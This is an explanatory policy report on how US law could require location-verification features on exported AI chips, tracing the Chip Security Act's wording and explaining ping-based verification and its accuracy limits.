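# Performance-based and design-prescriptive mandates for governance features on AI chips

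## What are the two ways to require a governance feature on an AI chip?

AI chips are the processors used to train and run AI models. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most of the ones sold abroad, and the US government restricts where those companies may send them. A *governance feature* is a function in a chip, its firmware, its software or its handling that lets an outside party check or limit where or how someone uses the chip. Lawmakers who want every exported chip to have one can write the law in two ways. A *performance-based mandate* requires a result, for instance that the exporter be able to prove where each chip is, and leaves the engineering to the company. A *design-prescriptive mandate* names a mechanism that every company must build.

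### Export controls and diversion

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, restricted advanced chips as a class in October 2022 and widened the restrictions a year later. An exporter needs a licence to ship a top-end chip to China, or to a data centre elsewhere whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China.

The export rules have changed several times since. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25% fee to the government. In January 2026, according to a legal summary on JD Supra, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its presumption of denial for such sales with case-by-case review. In November 2026 BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened the rules again. Exporters now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia,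 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS judged the risk of diversion there higher than normal.

*Diversion* is the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. It is fairly easy because of how chips are made and sold. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), points out that factories outside the United States make the chips, and that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the firm that will use it. Each sale gives smugglers an opportunity to divert the chip. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through purchases by universities and transshipment in Southeast Asia. In the largest criminal case so far, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia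 chips to a front company, which passed servers on to China.

BIS looks for smuggled chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to overseas customers. These methods have led to indictments, but BIS can't tell from them where any particular chip is today. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said that BIS had "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the initial export. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, is meant to close that gap by requiring location verification.

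Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Tavenner says they moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is consistent with *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, which gives a central estimate of 466,000 chips and a range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Because the chips differ in power, Epoch also converts the total into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a standard chip. That estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the central figure is roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

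Epoch estimated chip diversion to China in two ways. First, it added up publicly alleged diversions, about 157,000 chips, discounted them for allegations that may be false, and scaled the result up for undetected cases. Second, it multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers in China by a guess at each seller's yearly volume. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the published figure blends them. Their rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, though perhaps less than it seems, since some of the same cases inform both estimates. To scale for undetected cases, Epoch made a judgement that about a quarter of diversion is detected, partly because tax evasion is detected at about that rate, and allowed for a range of 10% to 80%.

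Evidence published since April 2026 is mixed on how many chips have been smuggled into China. About 50,000 of the chips in Epoch's tally belonged to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and Nvidia could not find them when it audited the company in late 2025. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch's model had allowed for the possibility that none of these chips went to China. But Grunewald also cites a press report that one broker helped arrange shipments of some 240,000 banned chips into China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

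The total is large and uncertain by a factor of about five. If Congress ordered vendors (the companies that design the chips) to reduce diversion by a set amount, such as halving it, no one could enforce the order, because no one could establish the starting figure. Lawmakers need something that an inspector can check on each chip, and location is the obvious candidate.

### Governance features, attestation and the root of trust

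*Location verification*, one of several governance features, covers any method of establishing where a chip is, from an inspector's visit to a measurement over the network. A policy proposal, *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, also lists offline licensing, which ties a chip's operation to a permit, and limits on the bandwidth between chips, which would make it harder to combine many of them to train a large model. According to the proposal, vendors could introduce some location checks with little delay, using functions already present on advanced chips, while other features may need years of research before they are secure. Nvidia already offers customers an opt-in location service, as the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes. Lawmakers still have to decide what to make compulsory and how to word the requirement.

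Most of the electronic methods depend on *attestation*, a signed statement that proves a chip's identity or the state of its software. The manufacturer places a secret key in a protected part of the chip, the *root of trust*, and keeps a record of the matching public key. The *verifier*, the party checking the evidence (such as a regulator, an accredited auditor or a foreign government), sends the chip a random number. The chip signs that number with its secret key, often together with a digest of the firmware it is running. The verifier checks the signature against the public key. A valid signature shows that this particular chip has just responded and, if the digest is included, which firmware it was running.

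The reply alone doesn't show where the chip was, so the verifier also needs other evidence, such as the time the reply took to arrive. The method also depends on the key staying secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. Someone with the key could leave a small computer at the approved address to answer the challenges and send the chip anywhere.

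### Means and ends, micro and macro

A regulator can require a governance feature on an AI chip through a performance standard or a design standard, a distinction that comes from the study of safety and environmental regulation. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) defines a performance standard as one that specifies the outcome and leaves the measures to the regulated firm. A design standard specifies exactly how to comply. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin et al., 2019) illustrates the difference with cars. A limit on exhaust emissions is a performance standard, and an order to fit a specific type of catalytic converter is a design standard.

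They also borrow from an earlier writer, Hemenway, a list of the three parts a performance standard must have: a requirement in words, a criterion in numbers, and a test of whether the firm has met both. The list is a useful check on any proposed chip law. For example, "Exporters must be able to verify location" is only a requirement. Without a distance and a way to test it, nobody can tell whether a product complies.

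US policy has officially preferred performance standards since at least 1993, when Executive Order 12866 told agencies to specify objectives rather than the manner of compliance. The preference rests more on economic reasoning than on measured results. In 2003, Coglianese and Nash searched the literature and asked specialists for any systematic study comparing the effects of performance and design standards, and found none. Coglianese (2019) still reported a "paucity" of such evidence in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*.

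A two-way split is also too coarse. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter from a study committee that included Coglianese, sorts rules along two dimensions. A rule may command an action (a means) or a result (an end), and it may target one link in the chain of causes (micro) or the ultimate problem (macro). For AI chips, the ultimate problem is that people obtain large amounts of computing power that the US government wants to deny them. A chip's location is one link in that chain. Combining the two dimensions gives four types of rule.

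*Micro-means* rules are what most people call prescriptive. The Academies' examples include an order to install a particular type of valve. A similar rule for chips would require every covered chip to contain a given signing circuit and run a given firmware routine. Compliance is easy to check because it depends only on whether the required parts are present. But a chip with the required circuit can still be in a country where it isn't allowed, and a vendor that invents a better circuit needs a waiver to use it.

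A *micro-ends* rule, usually called performance-based, requires a specific result, such as keeping sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit. For a chip, the exporter would have to show that the chip is within a set distance of its declared site, using any method that works. This shifts the difficulty to the regulator, who must find out whether the firm has achieved the result. The Academies caution that this monitoring can be expensive or unreliable, and Coglianese adds that firms may learn to satisfy the test and little else.

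*Macro-means* rules, or management-based rules, require a firm to study its own exposure to the problem and act on what it finds. BIS's November 2026 rule is already close to this type. It requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns or controls them. Such a duty suits a risk that varies by customer, but the regulator needs enough expertise to tell a serious inquiry from paperwork.

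The remaining type is the *macro-ends* rule, a general duty backed by liability. A vendor must keep its chips from reaching prohibited users, and pays a penalty if one does. The weakness is that the penalty comes after the chips have gone and doesn't bring them back. A vendor at the top of a long chain of resellers can also readily deny responsibility for where its chips end up. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, questioned by senators in December 2026, said he could not be held accountable for which companies his customers sold to.

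Some regulators use "performance-based" to mean a management duty, so the Academies invented their own terms. As used here, a performance-based mandate for location is a micro-ends rule, and a design-prescriptive mandate is a micro-means rule.

Both are therefore micro rules, which limits what either can achieve. Megaspeed installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald, writing days before the November rule, describes that arrangement as generally legal. Chips in those data centres would have passed a perfect location test. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a similar objection, using the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for a US company or working for an intermediary with ties to China. The objection seems right, but it is an argument for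 having other rules as well. BIS has since written one in its November rule, which requires a licence, wherever the chips are, when an overseas data centre supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

### One requirement at five levels

Coglianese and Nash describe pure performance standards and pure design standards as the two ends of a spectrum. A railway rule can require that trackside vegetation not become a fire hazard, or that it stay at least three feet from the track. Both are performance standards, but the three-foot rule leaves much less room for dispute. A rule against chip diversion can take at least five forms, from the loosest to the most specific.

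| Level | Wording of the rule | What the vendor still decides | What the verifier has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Prevent diversion." | Everything, including whether to use the chip at all or rely on contracts and customer checks | Whether the vendor did enough, usually after chips have gone missing |
| 2 | "Be able to show that the chip is not in a prohibited country." | The kind of evidence and its precision | Whether each vendor's evidence is convincing |
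| 3 | "Show location within X km at Y% confidence." | The method of measurement | Whether each vendor's method really attains X and Y |
| 4 | "Answer this standard challenge in this format." | The circuits and software that produce the answer | Whether the answer is valid, and whether the chip behind it deserves trust |
| 5 | "Include this circuit and firmware." | Very little | Whether the parts are present and unaltered |

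The steps differ in kind. Moving from "prevent diversion" to "be able to show" changes the duty from achieving an outcome to producing evidence, so a vendor can break the rule even if no chip is diverted. Adding a distance changes which chips fail. A chip moved from its approved data centre in Malaysia to a warehouse in Thailand is still outside China, so it satisfies the country rule but fails a rule that ties it to its declared site. The standard challenge is an *interface standard*, a common format and procedure for exchanging evidence. It prescribes the message in detail but not the chip's internal design. It sets no accuracy requirement unless one is added, so a legislature could sensibly adopt it together with the distance rule.

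Regulators often combine the two approaches. The US Federal Railroad Administration requires passenger cars to have a particular kind of crash-absorbing design and sets how much of the impact the cars must absorb in tests. Other regulators prescribe a design but add an equivalency clause, which lets a firm use another method if it can show that the method performs comparably.

Neighbouring levels can also differ little in practice. In *Wood v. General Motors* (1988), a case about air bags, a US appeals court said that a performance standard under which drivers must be able to see in the dark is "not very different" from a design standard under which cars must have lights, as quoted by Montgomery and colleagues. Coglianese states the general principle that if there is currently only one way to achieve a required end, a rule about ends gives no more freedom than a rule about means.

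A performance-based mandate for location verification would currently leave vendors little choice of method. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assessed five categories of method, including video inspections, inventory software and satellite positioning, for whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise, one of its authors, told Tavenner that only two methods currently meet all four criteria: physical inspection and ping-based location verification, which times a chip's signed reply to a trusted server to establish the chip's maximum distance from it. If a law required those four qualities and left the method open, vendors could choose between these two today, and a vendor that found regular inspections too expensive would have to use ping-based verification.

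Montgomery and colleagues reply to the court that infrared equipment may one day let drivers see in the dark more cheaply than headlights do. An alternative to stored keys may likewise emerge for chips. Tee and Happel propose to identify a chip by physical quirks of its hardware. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests, which don't settle much. A statute that named on-chip keys as the required mechanism would exclude this method however well it worked, while one that required only reliable identification would allow it. The freedom in a performance-based mandate may therefore be worth little when it passes but much more years later.

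A performance rule can also become prescriptive through its testing requirements. Montgomery and colleagues cite the US limits on nitrogen oxide emissions from engines. Manufacturers can choose the technology they use to meet the limits, but the environmental regulator has added so many testing requirements over the years that manufacturers employ teams of engineers to follow them. A location rule with a long enough test manual could become prescriptive in the same way.

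### What the two sides dispute

How prescriptive a chip mandate should be depends on three considerations: vendor flexibility, interoperability for verifiers, and the risk of weak vendor-specific implementations. Nvidia and AMD build different chips and know them better than BIS does, so a mandate that specifies only the result lets each look for the cheapest way to achieve it. An auditor or foreign government checking chips from several vendors would much rather learn one procedure than one per company, and may not be able to judge a proprietary method at all. A vendor whose customers gain nothing from being traceable has reason to build the least that will pass, and two products can return equally valid signatures even if one stores its key where a competent thief can reach it. A common design would let outside experts concentrate on finding the flaws in one mechanism, but any flaw they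 missed would be in every vendor's chips.

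## Which way does the Chip Security Act take?

The Chip Security Act began in May 2025 as a requirement to fit every exported AI chip with a certain kind of mechanism. Over the following year, its drafters moved it much closer to a performance-based mandate. The most recent public text, an amendment from June 2026, would require the Commerce Department to ensure that someone can reliably verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a prohibited country. The amendment also lists acceptable means and keeps some designs out of the mandate. It sets no figure for how reliable the verification must be, and it does not settle whether Commerce or the vendor would choose the mechanism.

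### How the wording changed

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Act on 15 May 2025. Congress has not yet passed it, and its central clause has gone through at least five versions.

| Version | Central wording | Deadline after enactment | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, bill as introduced | "outfitted with" mechanisms that "implement location verification" | 180 days | A prescribed kind of equipment, but no particular design |
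| July 2025, draft | "secured by" mechanisms that "implement location verification" | One year | A prescribed function, which procedures can also perform |
| August 2025, draft amendment to the defence bill | a mechanism that "permits location verification" | One year | A required capability |
| March 2026, committee version | a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" | One year | A required result, without a number |
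| June 2026, amendment to the defence bill | the same, "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" of the Commerce Secretary | One year | A required result whose extent Commerce helps to set |

The May 2025 text, which AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces, comes closest to a design-prescriptive mandate. It required products to be "outfitted with" a mechanism that "implements" location verification, so the product had to carry the mechanism and the mechanism had to do the verifying itself. But the bill defined a mechanism as anything based on software, firmware, hardware or physical security, so it prescribed a kind of equipment and left the design open.

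The July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) changed "outfitted with" to "secured by". The new wording made room for procedures such as audits, which can help to secure a chip but are not equipment that a chip can be outfitted with. The draft also added a list of acceptable mechanisms, beginning with on-site audits.

At the end of August, Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, changed "implement" to "permits". This was an unfinished discussion draft that still contained a drafter's bracketed question about which record Commerce should keep. A mechanism that permits verification only has to make it possible, so the draft, read literally, would let a chip comply even if nobody ever checked where it was.

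The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Supermicro. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but the official record, reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, gives a vote of 42 to 0. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's central clause, which no longer contains the phrase "location verification". The mechanism must now enable reliable verification of whether the chip "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". A day before the vote, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supported the bill, still described it as requiring "location verification mechanisms".

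*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which offered the Act for the defence bill in June, kept most of the committee's wording. The clause is performance-based because it states what a verifier must be able to find out but does not specify any equipment for doing so. On the five-level scale set out earlier, it matches "Be able to show that the chip is not in a prohibited country."

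This result is narrower than the one in the original bill. The May 2025 version would have required a licence holder to report any credible information that a chip was not at the location on its licence application. The June amendment defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary of Commerce adds. A chip moved from Malaysia to Thailand, as in the earlier example, has therefore not reached a destination of concern unless the Secretary lists Thailand. The Secretary could still keep a record of every chip's location and current user, but Rehman objects that this record is optional.

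The reporting duty also changed, and that could matter more than the change in verbs. At first, a firm had to report what it learned. The committee's version required a report whenever a mechanism *fails to confirm* that a chip has stayed out of a destination of concern, once the firm has had reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A firm would therefore have to report a chip that stops responding. This is a sensible trigger, because a smuggler would presumably disconnect a chip before letting it respond from China. The committee's version required a final rule that "includes" the reporting duty, but the June amendment weakened this to a rule that "may include" it.

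Two other phrases limit how much the clause demands. The June amendment gives the Secretary 210 days to send Congress a report recommending mechanisms, and the mandate then applies only "to the extent consistent with" that report. If the Secretary recommended nothing stronger than inventories for most countries, the mandate would go no further. Every version also limits the initial requirement to techniques (or, in August 2025, technology) that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. A method that matured six months later could be required only at the Act's later stage of "enhancements". The Secretary could also waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, on finding, among other things, that they unduly burden American competitiveness.

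### The accepted means

Under the June amendment, a chip security mechanism can be a periodic audit or inventory at the chip's approved site, or a periodic statement by the company running the chips that it can account for all of them. The amendment calls this statement an "attestation", but *operator certification* is a safer name here because it is a declaration by the company, not a signature from the chip. Ping-based location verification, which uses secure software or firmware and a trusted "landmark" server at a known place, also counts. So does any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that the Secretary determines can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern.

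Operator certification seems written for American cloud companies. The operator must keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. An American company running its own data centre in Malaysia could probably certify that, but a vendor that sold the same chips to an independent Malaysian buyer could not, because the vendor would no longer control them. The June amendment lets any entity the Secretary considers reliable sign the statement. However, the condition about continuous control still mentions only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear how a foreign operator would qualify.

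The catch-all clause has changed in the same way as the central clause. In the 2025 drafts, a new mechanism had to "achieve geolocation verification". Now it has to show that no illegal diversion took place, so a method that produces no coordinates could qualify. Tamper-evident seals combined with a video feed might be enough if the Secretary found them convincing.

The text does not quite support reading the list as a safe harbour, under which any vendor using a listed mechanism complies. The list defines what counts as a mechanism, but the central clause separately requires the mechanism to enable reliable verification. Commerce could therefore decide that a yearly inventory, though a mechanism by definition, is not reliable. One reason it might, according to Rehman, is that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, and a company with enough warning can move incriminating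 items off-site before the auditors arrive.

### Designs the Act leaves out

The June amendment also excludes from the mandate any mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A *kill switch* lets someone disable a chip remotely, and *geofencing* stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The exclusions also cover mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity, and location mechanisms that require physical changes to hardware.

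These are weaker than outright bans, because the amendment provides only that nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require such things. Vendors may still build them, and the amendment does not expressly forbid Commerce to require them under its other powers. In practice, though, the effect may be close to a ban, because an official who proposed mandatory geofencing under the Act would have to explain why Congress had specifically named geofencing as something it was not ordering.

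Excluding a design is a form of design rule, because it rules out some mechanisms however well they work. The amendment's exclusions vary in how prescriptive they are. The functionality exclusion is partly a performance standard, because it protects a result, the chip's normal operation, and gives kill switches and geofencing as examples of features that would impair it. The hardware exclusion concerns only the means. Even if a small change to the root of trust made secret keys much harder to extract, at little cost and with no loss of speed, the Act would not direct Commerce to require it for location verification.

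The wording of the hardware exclusion has improved. The 2025 drafts excluded any "hardware-based" location mechanism. The same drafts listed ping-based verification as acceptable, but it relies on a key stored in the chip's hardware, so a vendor could have argued that the exclusion covered it. The 2026 text instead excludes any mechanism that "requires physical changes to hardware", which lets Commerce use the security hardware that chips already contain. The new wording also fits the timetable, because vendors can update firmware within a year but would struggle to redesign and manufacture a chip in that time.

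The exclusions reversed the bill's original direction. The May 2025 text required Commerce to study ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips, which would have covered kill switches, and ways to verify what chips are being used for. The July draft deleted both requirements.

### No figure and no test

The Chip Security Act has only one of the three parts on Hemenway's list, the requirement in words. "Reliable" and "significant confidence" describe the standard but do not define it precisely. The June amendment sets no distance, no maximum rate of missed diversions or false alarms, no interval between audits, and no procedure for testing a mechanism.

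If a vendor had 100,000 chips abroad and its method wrongly flagged 1% of them at each check, every check would produce 1,000 false alarms. The amendment does not specify whether such a method would count as reliable.

Congress may be right not to write engineering figures into a statute, where they would be hard to change. Commerce has more expertise, and the amendment requires it to consult specialists in hardware security, privacy and export compliance. But the amendment does not require Commerce to supply the figures either. A final rule could repeat the word "reliable", and vendors would have to learn what it means from successive licensing decisions.

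### Who would choose the mechanism?

Under the Act's central clause, the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" every covered chip "to be secured by a chip security mechanism". The clause doesn't specify who must secure the chip. If Commerce copied it into its regulations, an exporter could use any mechanism that worked, because the clause requires only one and the word "or" joins the entries in the list of mechanisms.

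Other provisions suggest that Commerce would choose the mechanisms. The Secretary must recommend "a set of chip security mechanisms" and tell Congress which ones the department plans to propose. The Secretary may also require mechanisms that "vary by geographical region and by party", a power that would make little sense if Commerce could not require particular mechanisms. Rehman also reads the committee's version as leaving the selection to Commerce.

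On the most plausible reading, the Act lets Commerce choose the verification method or leave that choice to the companies it regulates. Commerce could accept operator certification from an American cloud company in Germany, require ping-based verification for a reseller in Malaysia, and let everyone else propose a method. The reseller would then face a design-prescriptive mandate and the others a performance-based one. The Act is therefore performance-based in what it requires of Commerce, but the kind of mandate vendors would face depends on the regulations.

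### The legal preference for performance rules

The official preference for performance standards would favour leaving the choice to vendors, but it has limits. Executive Order 12866 applies it only "to the extent feasible". Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's 2003 guide to regulatory analysis, which the Trump administration reinstated in 2025, also describes performance standards as generally superior. But it tells agencies to consider the cost of monitoring compliance, which for chips could be large if every vendor used its own method. Article 2.8 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade similarly requires governments to base product regulations on performance rather than design, but only "wherever appropriate".

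Export controls are exempt from some of these requirements, but not from Executive Order 12866. The order excludes rules that pertain to a military or foreign affairs function, except those on the import or export of non-defence goods. Although Commerce controls AI chips partly because they have military uses, they are commercial goods, so the order still covers rules about them. However, companies cannot enforce the order in court because it expressly creates no rights against the government.

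The larger exemption is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute under which BIS operates. Section 1762 exempts export-control rules from the ordinary requirements to publish a proposal and take public comments, and from the usual form of court review. Huizenga's June amendment would extend section 1762 to the Chip Security Act, but would still require Commerce to publish proposed regulations within 270 days and consult the public before issuing the final rule. A vendor that preferred its own mechanism could argue for it during that consultation. If Commerce prescribed a different one anyway, a court would be unlikely to overturn the decision on the ground that officials had neglected the alternatives.

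The trade agreement adds little pressure to use performance rules. Only another government could bring a complaint under it, and it recognises national security as a legitimate aim of regulation. It also deals mainly with goods entering a country's market, so it may not apply to a condition on exports. The preference for performance rules is therefore a default that Commerce should consider but can fairly easily set aside.

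Money may have more influence on the decision. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) put the government's cost for the committee's version at $12 million over 2026–2031. That would pay for the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to finalise regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. CBO does not list testing mechanisms among their tasks. If every vendor could propose its own mechanism, someone would have to judge whether each one was reliable, and ten people seem too few to do that on top of their other duties. Commerce might settle on a short list of approved mechanisms for that reason alone.

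The $12 million is not an estimate of what the Act would cost vendors. CBO's assessment of private-sector mandates also leaves out the cost of building and running the mechanisms, because new conditions on an export licence do not count as mandates under the law that defines them. The assessment covers only companies that need no licence but would have to give Commerce information on request. CBO expected their costs to stay below the $214 million annual threshold.

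### Status on 5 December 2026

The Act's route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, *Tech* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) carried a report that the Senate's package of agreed changes to the defence bill would include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, according to *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

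On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that the defence package could appear within days. Negotiators had not released the package's final text by 5 December.

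Descriptions of what the Act will contain differ on whether it will require a particular design. Faisal describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which fits the June amendment. But Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". A compulsory tag would be a design requirement, and the June amendment doesn't contain one.

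BIS has meanwhile tightened its controls, but the licence requirements and customer checks in its November 2026 rule do not require anyone to verify where a chip is after export. Nvidia, however, has announced that it will require some foreign cloud customers to run its own tracking software. For now, a legal duty to verify location depends on the defence bill. If the June timetable survives and the bill becomes law this month, Commerce would have to publish proposed regulations by about September 2027 and the final rule by that December.

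## What must a rule say to require location within a given accuracy?

If Congress leaves "reliable verification" undefined, the Commerce Department will have to define it. Naming a distance, the obvious approach, would not be enough by itself. Ping-based location verification, the electronic method most likely to supply the evidence, can show that a chip is close to a known place but not that it is far from one. Whether a given accuracy is good enough therefore depends on how near the chip is to a country where it isn't allowed. A workable rule would require evidence that the chip is outside that country. It would also have to deal with false alarms, chips that are switched off, and people trying to cheat.

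### How ping-based location verification works

The check is a timed attestation. A landmark server, for example one in a Singapore data centre, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer. When the signed reply arrives, the server stops the timer and checks the signature. The elapsed time is the *round-trip time*, or RTT.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. It has to cover the distance twice, and the chip spends part of the time computing. The chip's distance from the landmark, d, therefore has an upper limit:

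d ≤ v × (RTT − processing time) / 2

Here v is the signal's speed. If v is 200 km per millisecond, each millisecond of round-trip time left after subtracting processing time allows a distance of at most 100 km.

Round-trip time gives only a maximum distance, because congestion, a winding cable route or a deliberate pause can lengthen the trip, but nobody can shorten it below the time the signal needs. A chip that replies in 1 ms is within 100 km, while one that replies in 60 ms could be anywhere from the next room to 6,000 km away. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" for this reason. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says that a quick reply from a chip sold to Malaysia means officials "can rule out that the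 chip is further away". A smuggler cannot fake a location by slowing the reply. The delay only enlarges the possible area, perhaps to the whole globe, and AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could treat such a result as a warning sign.

All this depends on the random number and the signature. An ordinary internet ping has neither, so a machine that can guess the next request can send its answer early and appear closer than it is. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) reports that an adversary who combines early and late answers can fake a position within a few tens of kilometres of a chosen spot. A chip that must sign an unpredictable number cannot send a valid answer until the number arrives.

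The verifier may also have to rely on the vendor's figure for the processing time. Suppose a chip signs in 2 ms but the vendor declares 7 ms. The verifier then subtracts 5 ms too much, and the calculated limit is 500 km too small. A cautious verifier would subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could sign, or nothing, and accept a looser limit.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design note that draws on interviews with seven academics, has the chip prove its identity and open an encrypted connection before timing starts, because those steps are slow. Several landmarks then time short pings over the connection. Each landmark sends about 20 pings and keeps the fastest, because it has picked up the least extra delay. Each result gives a circle around one landmark, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. But the note also says that most AI chips can't run this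 exchange themselves, so the server's ordinary processor has to do it for them. The ping times then locate that processor, and the verifier needs further assurance that the AI chip is next to it.

The landmarks also have to be where the verifier thinks they are. Researchers often use RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measurement devices run by volunteers, who report the devices' positions themselves. *Trust, But Verify, Operator-Reported Geolocation* (2024) found that about half of the misplaced devices it identified were at least 1,000 miles from their reported positions. In an export check, if a landmark listed in Singapore were actually in Shenzhen, a fast reply from a chip smuggled into Shenzhen would make the chip appear to be in Singapore.

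### A chip in Johor and a chip in Hanoi

Suppose a chip's declared site is in Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centres just across the water from Singapore. If the chip answers a landmark in Singapore in 8 ms, after subtracting processing time, it is within 800 km of Singapore. It therefore can't be in mainland China or on the island of Hainan, which are both over 1,900 km away. This holds even if a smuggler uses a radio link or another connection that carries signals at the full speed of light, because 8 ms would then allow a distance of 1,200 km.

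An accuracy of 800 km is poor. The circle takes in all of peninsular Malaysia, much of Sumatra and the far south of Thailand. An official would learn almost nothing about whether the chip was still in its approved building, but could be sure that it was not in China.

If the chip's declared site were in Hanoi, with a landmark in the same city, the same 8 ms reply would place it within 800 km of that landmark. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the Chinese border at the nearest point, and the 800 km circle includes the Chinese cities of Nanning and Kunming. The reply would be as accurate as the one from Johor, but it would not show an export official whether the chip is in China.

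Adding landmarks helps only to a limited extent. If the chip is b km from the nearest point of the forbidden country, that point is at most b km farther from any landmark than the chip is. When every reply arrives at least b/100 ms later than a straight fibre could deliver it, that point lies inside every circle and the verifier can't exclude the country. At least one reply must therefore have less than b/100 ms of extra delay, including the delay from every bend in the cable and all the equipment along the way. This limit is a generous 19 ms or so for Johor, but only about 1.4 ms for Hanoi.

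Delays on some networks will exceed even the generous allowance. The design note warns that internet providers in less developed regions may route domestic traffic through other countries. If a provider in Johor sent its Singapore traffic through Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, the round trip would take over 50 ms, and a chip that had never moved would fail.

Measurements by Alpay and Alpay give some idea of the accuracy real networks allow. They rented GPUs (the type of processor most AI chips are) from cloud companies and timed the connections to the host machines. In one test, on an Nvidia B200, 169 RIPE Atlas devices responded. They discarded one that reported a physically impossible time and evidently had the wrong position on file. The nearest remaining device got an answer in 0.79 ms, which put the machine within 79 km of it. Combining the measurements placed the machine within 44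 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false sites they tried. For an older V100 chip in a region with fewer devices, the nearest reliable one gave a limit of 298 km. An earlier test with only 30 fixed reference points gave a tightest limit of 3,168 km and could not distinguish Sofia from Reykjavik.

A 79 km circle around a landmark in Hanoi would not reach China, but a 298 km circle would. In Johor, either circle would be small enough to exclude China. However, the hosts in these tests weren't trying to deceive anyone, and the timed reply came from the host's network connection, not from the GPU. The results are therefore better evidence of how accurately the method locates a network connection than of how well it would locate a smuggled chip.

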